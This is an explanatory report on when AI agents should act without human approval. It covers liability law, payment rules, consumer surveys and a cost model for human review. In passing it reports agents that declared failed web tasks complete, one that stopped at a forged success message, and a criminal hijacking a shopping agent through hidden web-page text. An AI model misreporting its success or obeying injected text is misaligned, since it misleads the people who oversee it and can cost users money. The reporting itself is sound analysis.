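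Requiring a person for denials but not for approvals makes sense because a wrong denial can harm the patient. The insurer pays for a scan that software wrongly approves, but a patient who is wrongly refused one may go without treatment, and many never appeal. An operator in another field could voluntarily apply the same reasoning and automate the answers that favour the customer. However, state insurance law generally does not cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and a clinician could formally comply by signing denials in a second or two without properly reviewing them.

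Prescribing is also reserved for licensed professionals in most places, though Utah has waived some of its rules for a pilot.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An operator may have to pay for an AI's mistakes even where the law lets the AI act alone. The best-known ruling on this concerns an airline's chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page that said the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

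Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not.

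In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard for an operator to argue against because it treats the chatbot like any other page of the company's website. An operator that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence, since the finding depended on a lack of reasonable care.

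The outcome could be more expensive if someone is hurt. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. If a defective AI recommends the wrong dose and injures a patient, the patient could claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the price of an unwanted plane ticket.

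### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the mother tells her agent to book a flight on the 14th for at most $400, but it buys a non-refundable ticket for the 15th at $620. Moffatt's case wouldn't help her much against the airline, because the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered. In most American states, a contract can be valid even if software made it and nobody reviewed the terms. She would need to recover the money from her bank or from the company that operates the agent.

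The bank's duty to refund the mother depends on whether she authorised the payment. For debit cards, US rules define an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. They exclude payments by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card details. Under the official commentary, if a relative or co-worker spends more than the consumer allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If regulators treat the agent like the relative, the mother bears the loss even though the agent ignored her limit. She also bears it if they treat the agent as her own tool, because she then counts as having made the payment herself.

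The credit card rules define authority more broadly, to include the appearance of authority, and giving an agent a card to shop with may create that appearance. A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, but here the airline did deliver. The mother has a stronger case if a criminal takes over the agent with text hidden on a web page, because she never gave the criminal any authority. The wording of these rules predates AI agents, and it is uncertain how courts will apply it to them.

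European rules involve the payer more directly. A payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and for most online payments the bank must require the customer to authenticate the specific amount and payee. A European mother would normally see "€620" in her banking app before the money left her account. One exemption covers many payments up to €30, so a grocery agent could buy small items without asking. EU consumers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but not from a flight booking.

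Payment companies have promised less than their advertising may suggest. Visa and Mastercard both have "zero liability" policies, but these cover only unauthorised transactions, so they raise the same question as the statutes about whether the customer authorised the agent's purchase. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with dozens of payment and technology companies, the customer signs a digital mandate that records what the agent may buy, or approves the final basket. A mandate with a $400 limit would give the mother good evidence that the agent had exceeded her instructions, but the protocol does not by itself oblige anyone to refund her.

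Consumers seem to have noticed the gap. Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that 15% of 2,080 British adults surveyed in June 2026 trusted AI agents to deal with problems when a transaction breaks down. ACI Worldwide, the payment processor that commissioned the survey, called for "clear accountability when things go wrong". An operator that wants customers to stop confirming purchases could respond by promising to refund any purchase outside the customer's instructions.

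### Whether oversight protects people or shifts blame

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that laws requiring human oversight often fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people judging when to overrule an algorithm, which research suggests people do badly. He also argues that the requirement does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to scrutinise both before the algorithm is adopted.

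In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes over the design of the systems around them. The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, fits the pattern. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

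Defenders of oversight can point out that it has purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine roles for the person, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the people affected with dignity and slowing a process down. They also criticise lawmakers for adding a person without specifying that person's role. OQ wanted someone to explain her score and correct her records, so a right to human intervention could have helped her even if reviewers are generally poor at spotting wrong scores.

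The laws discussed here also place most of the legal burden on companies. A lender that breaks Article 22 can itself be fined, and Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt. The worry about blame is therefore more convincing inside a company, where managers may discipline a reviewer who approved a bad decision while working under a quota of hundreds a day. Green's demand for evidence would help that reviewer, because a company that had to show its checks worked would have to give staff enough time to do them.

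With consumer agents, the customer is often the person in the crumple zone. If the mother taps "confirm" on the $620 ticket, she has authorised the payment and has little case left against the bank. That is fair if the screen showed her the date and the price and she had time to read them. If the agent displayed only "Complete your booking?", the operator would have evidence of her consent without having given her a real chance to catch the mistake.

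## Finding out how much autonomy people will grant

Where the law leaves the choice open, an operator still has to find out what its customers will accept. In one 2026 survey, 9% of consumers said they would let a shopping agent buy things on its own, while in another 69% did. Most of the gap comes from what the researchers asked, so a percentage is of little use to an operator who doesn't know the question behind it.

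### What the 2026 surveys asked

The largest survey comes from the consultancy Accenture. In *Talk to my AI agent*, Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026) found that 74% of consumers would have an agent carry out a specific instruction, such as organising the return of a pair of shoes. Fewer, 32%, would let it choose what to buy within a budget, and they would check its choice before paying. Only 9% would let it start and complete purchases by itself within limits they set, such as $200 a week for groceries.

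In a poll by Visa and the research firm Morning Consult, 58% of Americans were comfortable with an AI agent comparing prices, 38% with it completing a purchase, and 27% with it spending money without limits. In the same poll, 60% would not let AI spend anything without their approval.

The accounting and consulting firm EY reports in *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) that 16% of the people it surveyed had, in the previous six months, used AI that acted for them without human intervention.

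| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | Would "empower an agent to act autonomously within defined boundaries" | 9% | Advice to brands and retailers on AI agents |
| Visa | 2,000 US adults, January and February 2026 | Comfortable with AI spending "autonomously without limits" | 27% | Card payments |
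| Visa | The same 2,000 adults | Would not let AI "spend any amount without approval" | 60% | Card payments |
| EY | 18,152 people in 23 markets | Have used AI that acts for them "without human intervention" | 16% | Advice to companies on AI |

The quoted words are the companies' own descriptions of their results, and the questionnaires may have put things differently.

### Why the figures disagree

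Accenture's 9% is lower than Visa's 27% partly because Accenture asked about a more independent agent, one that decides when to buy as well as what. The answer options also contribute to the gap. For each stage of a purchase, Accenture's respondents could say that the agent should handle it completely, act once they had validated its choice, work on it with them, or leave it to them. Someone who is fairly relaxed about agents but wants final approval will pick the second answer. Visa reported people's comfort with each arrangement separately, so the same person could count as comfortable with several. Attitudes also differ between countries, and Visa surveyed only one.

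Visa's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 27% accept unlimited spending and 60% refuse any spending without approval, at most 13% would accept a $20 limit but not an unlimited budget. One would expect that group to be much larger, because a $20 limit puts far less money at risk. Some respondents may have felt "comfortable" with the idea in general but would not "allow" it with their own card.

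The 69% comes from the marketing agency Croud. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that this share would let AI buy something without asking them to approve the individual transaction. At most 40% of Visa's respondents can have been willing to let AI spend without approval, but the two results could both be accurate if some people count a standing rule as approval. If the mother has told her agent to reorder detergent whenever it costs less than $10, she could tell Croud that she doesn't approve each transaction and tell Visa that the agent spends nothing without her approval. Croud's 69% also includes anyone who would let AI buy even one kind of thing this way. A YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which did not specify whether anyone would approve the purchase, found a share in between, with 42% at least somewhat likely to let AI buy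 things for them.

More people told EY they had used AI that acts alone (16%) than told Accenture they would let it shop alone, but EY's figure covers much more than shopping. It includes people who let AI handle banking tasks (11%) and people who had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi (9%). The 9% is hard to believe if it refers to driverless taxis, since even in Los Angeles County only 5% of residents had recently used one, and EY gave equal weight to all 23 markets, including Denmark and New Zealand. Some respondents probably counted a car that keeps itself in its lane. Others may have counted a grocery subscription that repeats the same order every week without AI. People often don't know whether software acted alone, so a survey is a poor way to measure how often it does.

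The sponsors benefit if readers believe that AI agents are about to spread and that the sponsors can solve the remaining distrust. Visa found that 36% of Americans trust AI systems backed by a bank and 35% those enabled by a payment network, against 28% for independent agents. Visa's *B2AI the rise of AI commerce* then lists ways to build trust, including identity verification, secure credentials and dispute resolution, which card networks are well placed to supply. Accenture's report opens with the finding that 74% of consumers would sooner trust an AI agent than a best friend to buy something for them, and gives the 9% figure further down. Both companies published the less convenient numbers too, so their interests show more in their choice of headline than in their data. Not all sponsors favor the same conclusion. Gartner (2026), which advises marketers, surveyed 322 US consumers and found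 that no more than 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for goods such as household supplies. It told its clients to concentrate on tools for research and comparison.

An operator can avoid most of these problems by asking its own customers about one concrete action. A grocery service could describe an $85 basket of the customer's usual items, say that the order will go through at 8 p.m. unless the customer cancels it, and offer "ask me first" as an alternative. The answers would apply only to that kind of order at that service, but those are the orders the operator has to decide about.

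### Independent polls

University pollsters, who have no AI agent to sell, find more caution, although they mostly ask about decisions that affect people's lives more than buying groceries does. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 US adults, which covered hiring, lending, university admissions, parole and who should get a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and roughly half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) did not want AI used at all. More would let AI help a person decide, but they were still a minority, at 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

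These answers concern decisions about people, such as the refusal of the father's car loan, so they are little help in predicting whether he would let an agent buy yoghurt. Public opinion also only weakly constrains decisions about people. Nine in ten Americans would not leave the final decision on a loan to AI, yet lenders already let software refuse instant credit, and applicants have no setting to prevent this.

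The most revealing question appears in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it removes doubt about accuracy, the usual reason for wanting a person. The poll asked 1,397 US adults, reached by calling random telephone numbers, to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. Many may have assumed that two readers catch more than one does, a reasonable guess that needs testing. Others may want somebody who can explain the result to them. Either way, better accuracy figures may take a long time to win over an operator's customers.

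Wider use alone does not seem to make the public more willing to grant AI autonomy either. In the Rutgers data, the share of Americans who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed and stood at 46%. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

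### Willingness by task

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on everyday tasks. The researchers surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, recruited first through the researchers' own networks and then mostly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from every area, which produced 2,601 responses and let the researchers compare the same person's answers across areas.

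Respondents imagined that an AI could do the whole task, then answered the question "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The five possible answers ranged from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (scored 4).

| Area of life | Examples of tasks | Mean score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights, tracing a lost bag | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting emails, scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
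| Learning | Practising a language, making flashcards | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling subscriptions, combining accounts | 2.07 |
| Work | Preparing expenses, reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Managing medication, interpreting symptoms | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories, editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

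Overall, 15% of responses were for complete automation and 16% were for none. The 15% is a share of responses, so it doesn't mean 15% of people want AI to take over everything. Averages also hide some disagreement. In personal finance, 17% of responses were for AI doing the entire task and nearly 19% were for it doing nothing, so any single default for a banking agent would annoy many customers.

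Travel comes first in this list but last in Accenture's, where only 7% would let an agent buy hotels and flights autonomously. The two results are compatible. Only one of the five travel tasks involves booking, and the others include writing a packing list and comparing routes to work. More importantly, Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of the work the AI should do, not whether a person should check it. The mother could want her agent to do all the searching, comparing and form-filling for the wedding flight and still want to approve the purchase herself.

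The researchers suggest distinguishing how much of a task the AI carries out from how far the person stays involved, who leads, and who has the authority to approve or overrule. They conclude from people's written comments that many want the AI to do much of the work while a person keeps control of the important decisions. One respondent wanted an appointment-booking agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable comments explicitly mentioned review, approval or a right to overrule, whereas 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action itself. Some people surely take their right to refuse for granted and don't mention it, but the comments are weaker evidence for an approval step than the researchers' summary suggests.

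Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each factor relates to the amount of automation people want, holding the other factors constant. Trust in the AI agent mattered most. Each additional point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, so the gap between no trust and complete trust would be almost half the length of the automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for that task before (by 0.16 points), if they expected it to save them money, and if they wanted the AI to lead when it works with a person. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. The effects of savings and lost fulfilment were modest, at about 0.07 and 0.08 points for each step on their scales.

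Privacy had no detectable effect after this adjustment, although people worried about it a good deal, especially in mental health and finance. General attitude to AI, political orientation and the amount of collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict the answers either. The privacy result doesn't show that an operator can neglect privacy, because worry about data may make people trust an agent less, and a regression that holds trust constant leaves that effect out of its estimate for privacy.

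The same caution applies to trust. People answered all these questions in one sitting, and someone who likes the idea of an AI travel agent will tend to rate it highly on every scale. The respondents were also unusually keen on the technology, with 62% holding a positive view of AI and 54% using language models at least daily. The wider public would probably choose complete automation less often. The respondents were also judging imaginary agents, whose mistakes they had never experienced.

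### Keeping control of a trusted AI

A small experiment from October 2026 shows how far trust and delegation can diverge. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, recruited 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, all from engineering courses and most from computer science. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after picking up a blanket. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

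In 217 of the 392 trials, participants gave a trust rating of 3 or 4, but they kept control in 172 of those (79.3%). They wanted to verify the output in 146 trials and rejected the AI's help altogether in the other 26.

Trust still made a large difference. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. The change was concentrated at the top of the scale. Participants chose full delegation in 12% of the trials they rated 3 and 42% of those they rated 4, but in only three of the 175 trials they rated below 3. If households behave similarly, hardly any customers will give up the approval step when an operator raises their trust from poor to fairly good, and most of the change will come when trust is nearly complete.

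The participants were only stating an intention, though. No similar task followed, so they never had to spend time verifying, whereas a parent with forty items in a basket does. The students' 79.3% therefore probably overstates how much people check in practice. Chiatti and colleagues propose instead to record how much users hand over during a real task, what they inspect, and whether they notice a problem and take back control. They have not yet run that study. An operator with a grocery agent already has much of the data, since its app can log which baskets customers open before the deadline and which they change.

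### What users do when they have the choice

People sometimes rely on AI more than their opinion of it would suggest. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 21% said they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. So some of the people who acted on unchecked answers probably don't generally trust AI. Perhaps the matter was too small to be worth checking, as it is for the father when he lets the mediocre grocery orders through.

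Both figures still depend on what people remember and admit. The best records of actual behaviour come from Claude Code. After about 750 sessions, its users let it run without manual approval about twice as often, but also interrupted it in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the increase in interruptions is, and even experienced users do leave the agent alone in about nine turns out of ten. Part of the increase may only reflect a change in how people stop the agent. Someone who approves every action can refuse permission, but someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt.

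Growing trust is only one possible explanation for the first change. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic points out that some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had, once they knew it better. People who disliked working with an agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would handle permissions by default on most of its plans for individuals and teams. A programmer who lets the agent run today may never have made a decision about it, so the same measurement would now be weaker evidence of willingness to grant autonomy.

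Anthropic reports that its own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct. That would be a good reason to loosen supervision, and a better one than habit, but employees of the company that makes the agent are not typical users.

Some programmers who start by approving each action later switch to looser supervision, but they are poor evidence of how quickly a household would do the same. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions. A family that orders groceries once a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 orders. Programmers can also usually run the code to see whether it works and restore the previous version if it doesn't. The mother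 can't test a flight before she buys it, and the father may never learn that another dose would have suited him better.

### What moves the threshold

People are less willing to delegate when the stakes are higher, but they don't judge stakes by money alone. Among EY's respondents, 36% preferred AI to redeem discounts and loyalty offers by itself, compared with 14% for investment decisions. In Accenture's survey, recurring services such as insurance, phone contracts and utilities ranked first at every level of delegation. They scored 12.5% for fully autonomous purchasing, followed by groceries and other routine supplies at 8.6%. Insurance costs more than groceries, and a lapse in cover could ruin a family, but few people enjoy choosing a policy. Wright and colleagues argue that consumers delegate what feels like a chore and keep the choices that mean something to them, even easy ones. One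 person they interviewed in Hong Kong would let an agent buy plane tickets but wanted to pick the seat.

Wheeler and colleagues' regression partly supports this. People wanted automation less when they worried that it would make their lives less fulfilling. A task's effect on their long-term well-being or identity, or on the people they care about, made no measurable difference once the other factors were held constant. Customers may therefore be willing to hand over a dull task in which a mistake would do great harm. An operator can learn from their willingness which approval steps they will be glad to lose, but not which ones are safe to remove.

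Reversibility probably matters too, though the surveys provide only indirect evidence. Many purchases are difficult to undo after payment, and Wright and colleagues found that just 12% of respondents were open to an agent handling payment autonomously. People were more willing to delegate negotiation and post-purchase tasks such as returns. Nearly a third (31%) said that trying an agent on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous ones. These answers don't separate the effect of reversibility from the effects of price and effort. An airline could test reversibility on its own by offering half of its customers an agent that books refundable tickets and the other half one that books non-refundable tickets at the same price, then comparing how many in each group switch off the confirmation step.

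People who have more experience with AI tend to be more willing to delegate to it, perhaps because of that experience. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task tended to want more automation. The odds that the Milan students would delegate rose by about 22% with each of the seven videos, although their trust showed no similar rise. They may have got used to the AI or become tired. Bad experiences make people less willing to delegate. Participants in the groups that saw deliberately wrong answers were much less inclined to do so, which fits the research on algorithm aversion, but there were only 13 of them. An operator that starts with small purchases will therefore make users more willing to delegate only if the agent handles those purchases well.

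Doubts about whose interests an agent serves matter more as it does more alone. If a chatbot recommends three kinds of yoghurt and puts a sponsored brand first, the shopper can ignore it. If the agent buys the sponsored brand itself, nobody in the family may notice, and the agent will buy it again next week. Wright and colleagues found that personalisation mattered when people considered letting an agent choose for them, and that the agent's perceived impartiality became a key requirement when they considered letting it buy without approval. According to WrittenlyHub's *77% Users Use AI To Shop But Won't Let It Spend*, a Harris Poll survey of 2,180 Americans found that 75% would trust shopping agents less if paid advertising influenced their recommendations. ChatGPT had started showing advertisements two months before those results came out.

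Many people start out suspicious. YouGov (2026) found that only 32% of Americans trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions. Russell, in *Survey*, reports that 46.5% of consumers polled by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, did not trust any company to manage purchases for them. It is less clear how much these doubts affect what people do. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents whether they thought the agent would put its provider's business goals ahead of their needs, but left the answers out of the main regression. Nearly 40% of Americans told Visa that an AI tool had led them to buy something they would not normally have considered. They may have been pleased with the purchase, or they may have been steered. An operator that earns commission on its agent's purchases could let customers judge whether they were steered by showing, next to each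 item in the order history, the commission the seller paid and which cheaper product the agent passed over.

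## Calculating when review is worth its cost

Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and how many mistakes a reviewer would catch.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 flight bookings and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $600 because the ticket is non-refundable. Without review, the 100 wrong bookings cost $60,000. If a person checks every booking before payment, at $1 of their time each, and catches half of the mistakes, the reviews cost $10,000 and prevent $30,000 of losses. With a better agent that gets only 0.1% wrong, the reviews still cost $10,000 but prevent only $3,000 of losses, so dropping them would be cheaper.

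Reviewers also stop some actions that were correct. If the mother queries a good booking, the fare may rise before the agent tries again. The full calculation therefore needs six quantities:

- p, the share of actions the AI gets wrong
- L, the loss from each error
- d, the share of errors the reviewer catches
- r, the cost of a review
- f, the share of correct actions the reviewer wrongly stops
- G, the cost of each wrongful stop

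A review saves p × d × L on average, because the AI has to make an error and the reviewer has to catch it. It costs r, plus f × G for every correct action. When p is small, nearly all actions are correct, so review pays when

p × d × L > r + f × G

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, at which reviewing a case costs exactly as much as it saves:

break-even error rate = (r + f × G) / (d × L)

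### Three worked cases

The figures below are illustrative, and they assume that reviewers never stop a correct action (f = 0).

| Action | Loss per error (L) | Cost of review (r) | Errors caught (d) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery order | $15 | $0.25 | 50% | 3.3%, or 1 in 30 |
| Flight booking | $600 | $1 | 50% | 0.33%, or 1 in 300 |
| Prescription renewal | $5,000 | $5 | 80% | 0.125%, or 1 in 800 |

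An agent that gets 1% of its actions wrong could order the groceries without review but should not book the flight or renew the prescription without it. The break-even rate rises when reviewers block correct actions. If the mother blocks 2% of good bookings and each delay adds $20 to the fare, the break-even rate for the flight rises from 0.33% to 0.47%.

The break-even rate compares reviewed AI with unreviewed AI, but it may be better to use neither. Without review, an agent that gets 0.3% of bookings wrong loses an average of $1.80 per booking, which is worthwhile if the agent saves the mother an hour of searching. When a review takes almost as long as the task, the household may as well do the task itself. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated companies, full review still leaves a saving when the AI copies fields out of documents, but not when the work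 depends on judgement.

### How much a reviewer catches

Real reviewers may catch far fewer than half of the errors. If they catch 13.6%, the rate in an experiment discussed later, the break-even error rate for the flight rises to about 1.2%. At an error rate of 1%, a $1 review would save only 82 cents, but unreviewed bookings would still lose an average of $6 each. The operator should then improve the review, drop it or stop offering the booking.

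A reviewer's own skill at the task predicts d poorly. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) describes two language models that each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. When they reviewed a third model's answers, one finished with 51 more correct answers than the other.

Reviewers also decide how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search that becomes less likely to find an error with each further minute. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, then ten minutes to fix if caught or ten hours if missed. Checking saves time on average only while the chance of an error is above about 0.85%. For any AI with a higher error rate, the reviewer minimizes the expected total time by checking until the chance of a remaining error falls to that level. Improving the AI therefore shortens the review but does not reduce the mistakes that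 reach customers until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85% and its work can go unchecked.

In the same model, a reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can lose 33.5 minutes per case, counting later repairs. One who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested overtrust by giving an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, financial briefs to review, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it let no errors through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with errors. People may respond less sharply to a stated error rate, but an operator that advertises its agent's accuracy to its own reviewers probably lowers d.

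*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make the whole system less safe.

### What an undo button changes

An undo button reduces L. Suppose the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the mother notices 70% of wrong bookings in that time, and each cancellation takes $10 worth of her time. The average mistake then costs $187 instead of $600, and the break-even rate rises from 0.33% to about 1.1%.

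Even that figure is too low if the check before payment and the confirmation email reveal the same mistakes. If the mother would notice a wrong date on the payment screen, she would probably also notice it an hour later in her inbox. If she would have caught every such error in time anyway, each catch before payment saves only the $10 for cancelling, and the break-even rate rises to 20%. The check is worth more if it covers something the email would not reveal, such as a clash with the exam on the fridge calendar.

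For the prescription, undo works only until the father takes the first tablet.

When a loss is hard to price, an operator can use the formula to calculate how expensive a mistake would have to be for review to be worth its cost. For a booking agent with an error rate of 0.2%, that threshold is $1,000. Lijo does a similar calculation for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They worked faster but made more mistakes, so the tool saved time overall only if someone could later undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

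### Chow's rule for single cases

An average error rate hides differences between bookings. Suppose the agent gets 40 of 10,000 bookings wrong, or 0.4%, which is just above break-even, and 30 of those mistakes are among 1,000 difficult bookings, which have several stops or a passenger whose passport name differs from the one on the account.

| What people review | Cost of reviews | Errors left | Loss from errors | Total |
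|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 40 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Everything | $10,000 | 20 | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| The 1,000 difficult bookings | $1,000 | 25 | $15,000 | $16,000 |

Reviewing only the difficult bookings is the cheapest policy, even though it leaves five more errors than reviewing everything. C. K. Chow derived the general rule in 1970 for software that sorts cases into categories and can decline to answer. If an error costs 1 and passing the case to a person costs c, the software should decide alone only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which makes the threshold 80%. The estimate of that chance doesn't need to be precise enough to distinguish 88% from 96%, because both are above the threshold.

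Chow's simple version treats review as a fixed cost and ignores the errors a reviewer misses. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes those errors and shows that a single threshold is generally wrong for actions with different stakes. With the values of d used here, the threshold is one minus the break-even error rate: 96.7% for the groceries, 99.67% for the flight and 99.875% for the prescription. The cost of review can also vary, since an itinerary with four stops takes longer to check than a return ticket. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this in its statement of the rule.

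### When stated confidence misleads

Chow assumed that the software knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong. In the flight example, an agent that claims 99.9% confidence in every booking would send none for human review, and the cost would return to $24,000.

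*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) describes one set-up in which GPT-4o mini, an older model, reported 100% confidence for every support ticket but was right about 46% of the time. Newer models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy on 102 chart-reading questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 98%, but it was right 84% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89% and was right 97% of the time. Applied to these confidence levels, Chow's rule would send too few of Gemini's answers to human review and too many of Fable's.

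Agents that carry out tasks have a similar problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence that it succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks that had been deliberately made harder. Four of six text-based agents declared nearly every run complete, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a shopping return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status.

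An operator can use its records to correct confidence scores that are too high or too low overall. If bookings marked "99%" are right 95% of the time, it can read 99% as 95%. This doesn't help if the scores don't separate good cases from bad. When Gupta recalibrated GPT-4o mini, its confidence became 48% for every ticket, which was about right on average but gave no reason to review one ticket before another. Similarly, a booking agent that reports 99.6% for all 10,000 flights in the example is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the difficult ones.

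*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared methods of scoring confidence in a small language model's answers. The scores the model gave its own answers were among the best calibrated, but they took only eight different values across 10,705 answers and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state was worse calibrated but much better at ranking the answers, and using it allowed the largest share of answers to be automated at high accuracy targets.

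Ranking cases more accurately by how likely the AI is to be wrong can save a lot of human work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach the same target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An operator choosing an agent should therefore compare both how many mistakes each one makes and how well it identifies which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

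### When nobody knows the error rate

These calculations require the agent's error rate, p, but a new agent has no record from which to estimate it. If an operator checks n actions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that an agent's error rate is below break-even, the operator would need about 90 grocery orders, 900 flight bookings or 2,400 prescriptions, all without errors. A family that books four flights a year would take 225 years to reach 900, so only the operator can collect this evidence.

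The checks must also be much more careful than ordinary approvals. If reviewers miss half of the errors, an operator can conclude from 900 bookings without a reported mistake only that the error rate is probably below 0.67%, twice the break-even rate. Lonkar warns that similar cases may share errors, so 900 bookings on one airline's website are weaker evidence about the error rate than 900 spread across many sites.

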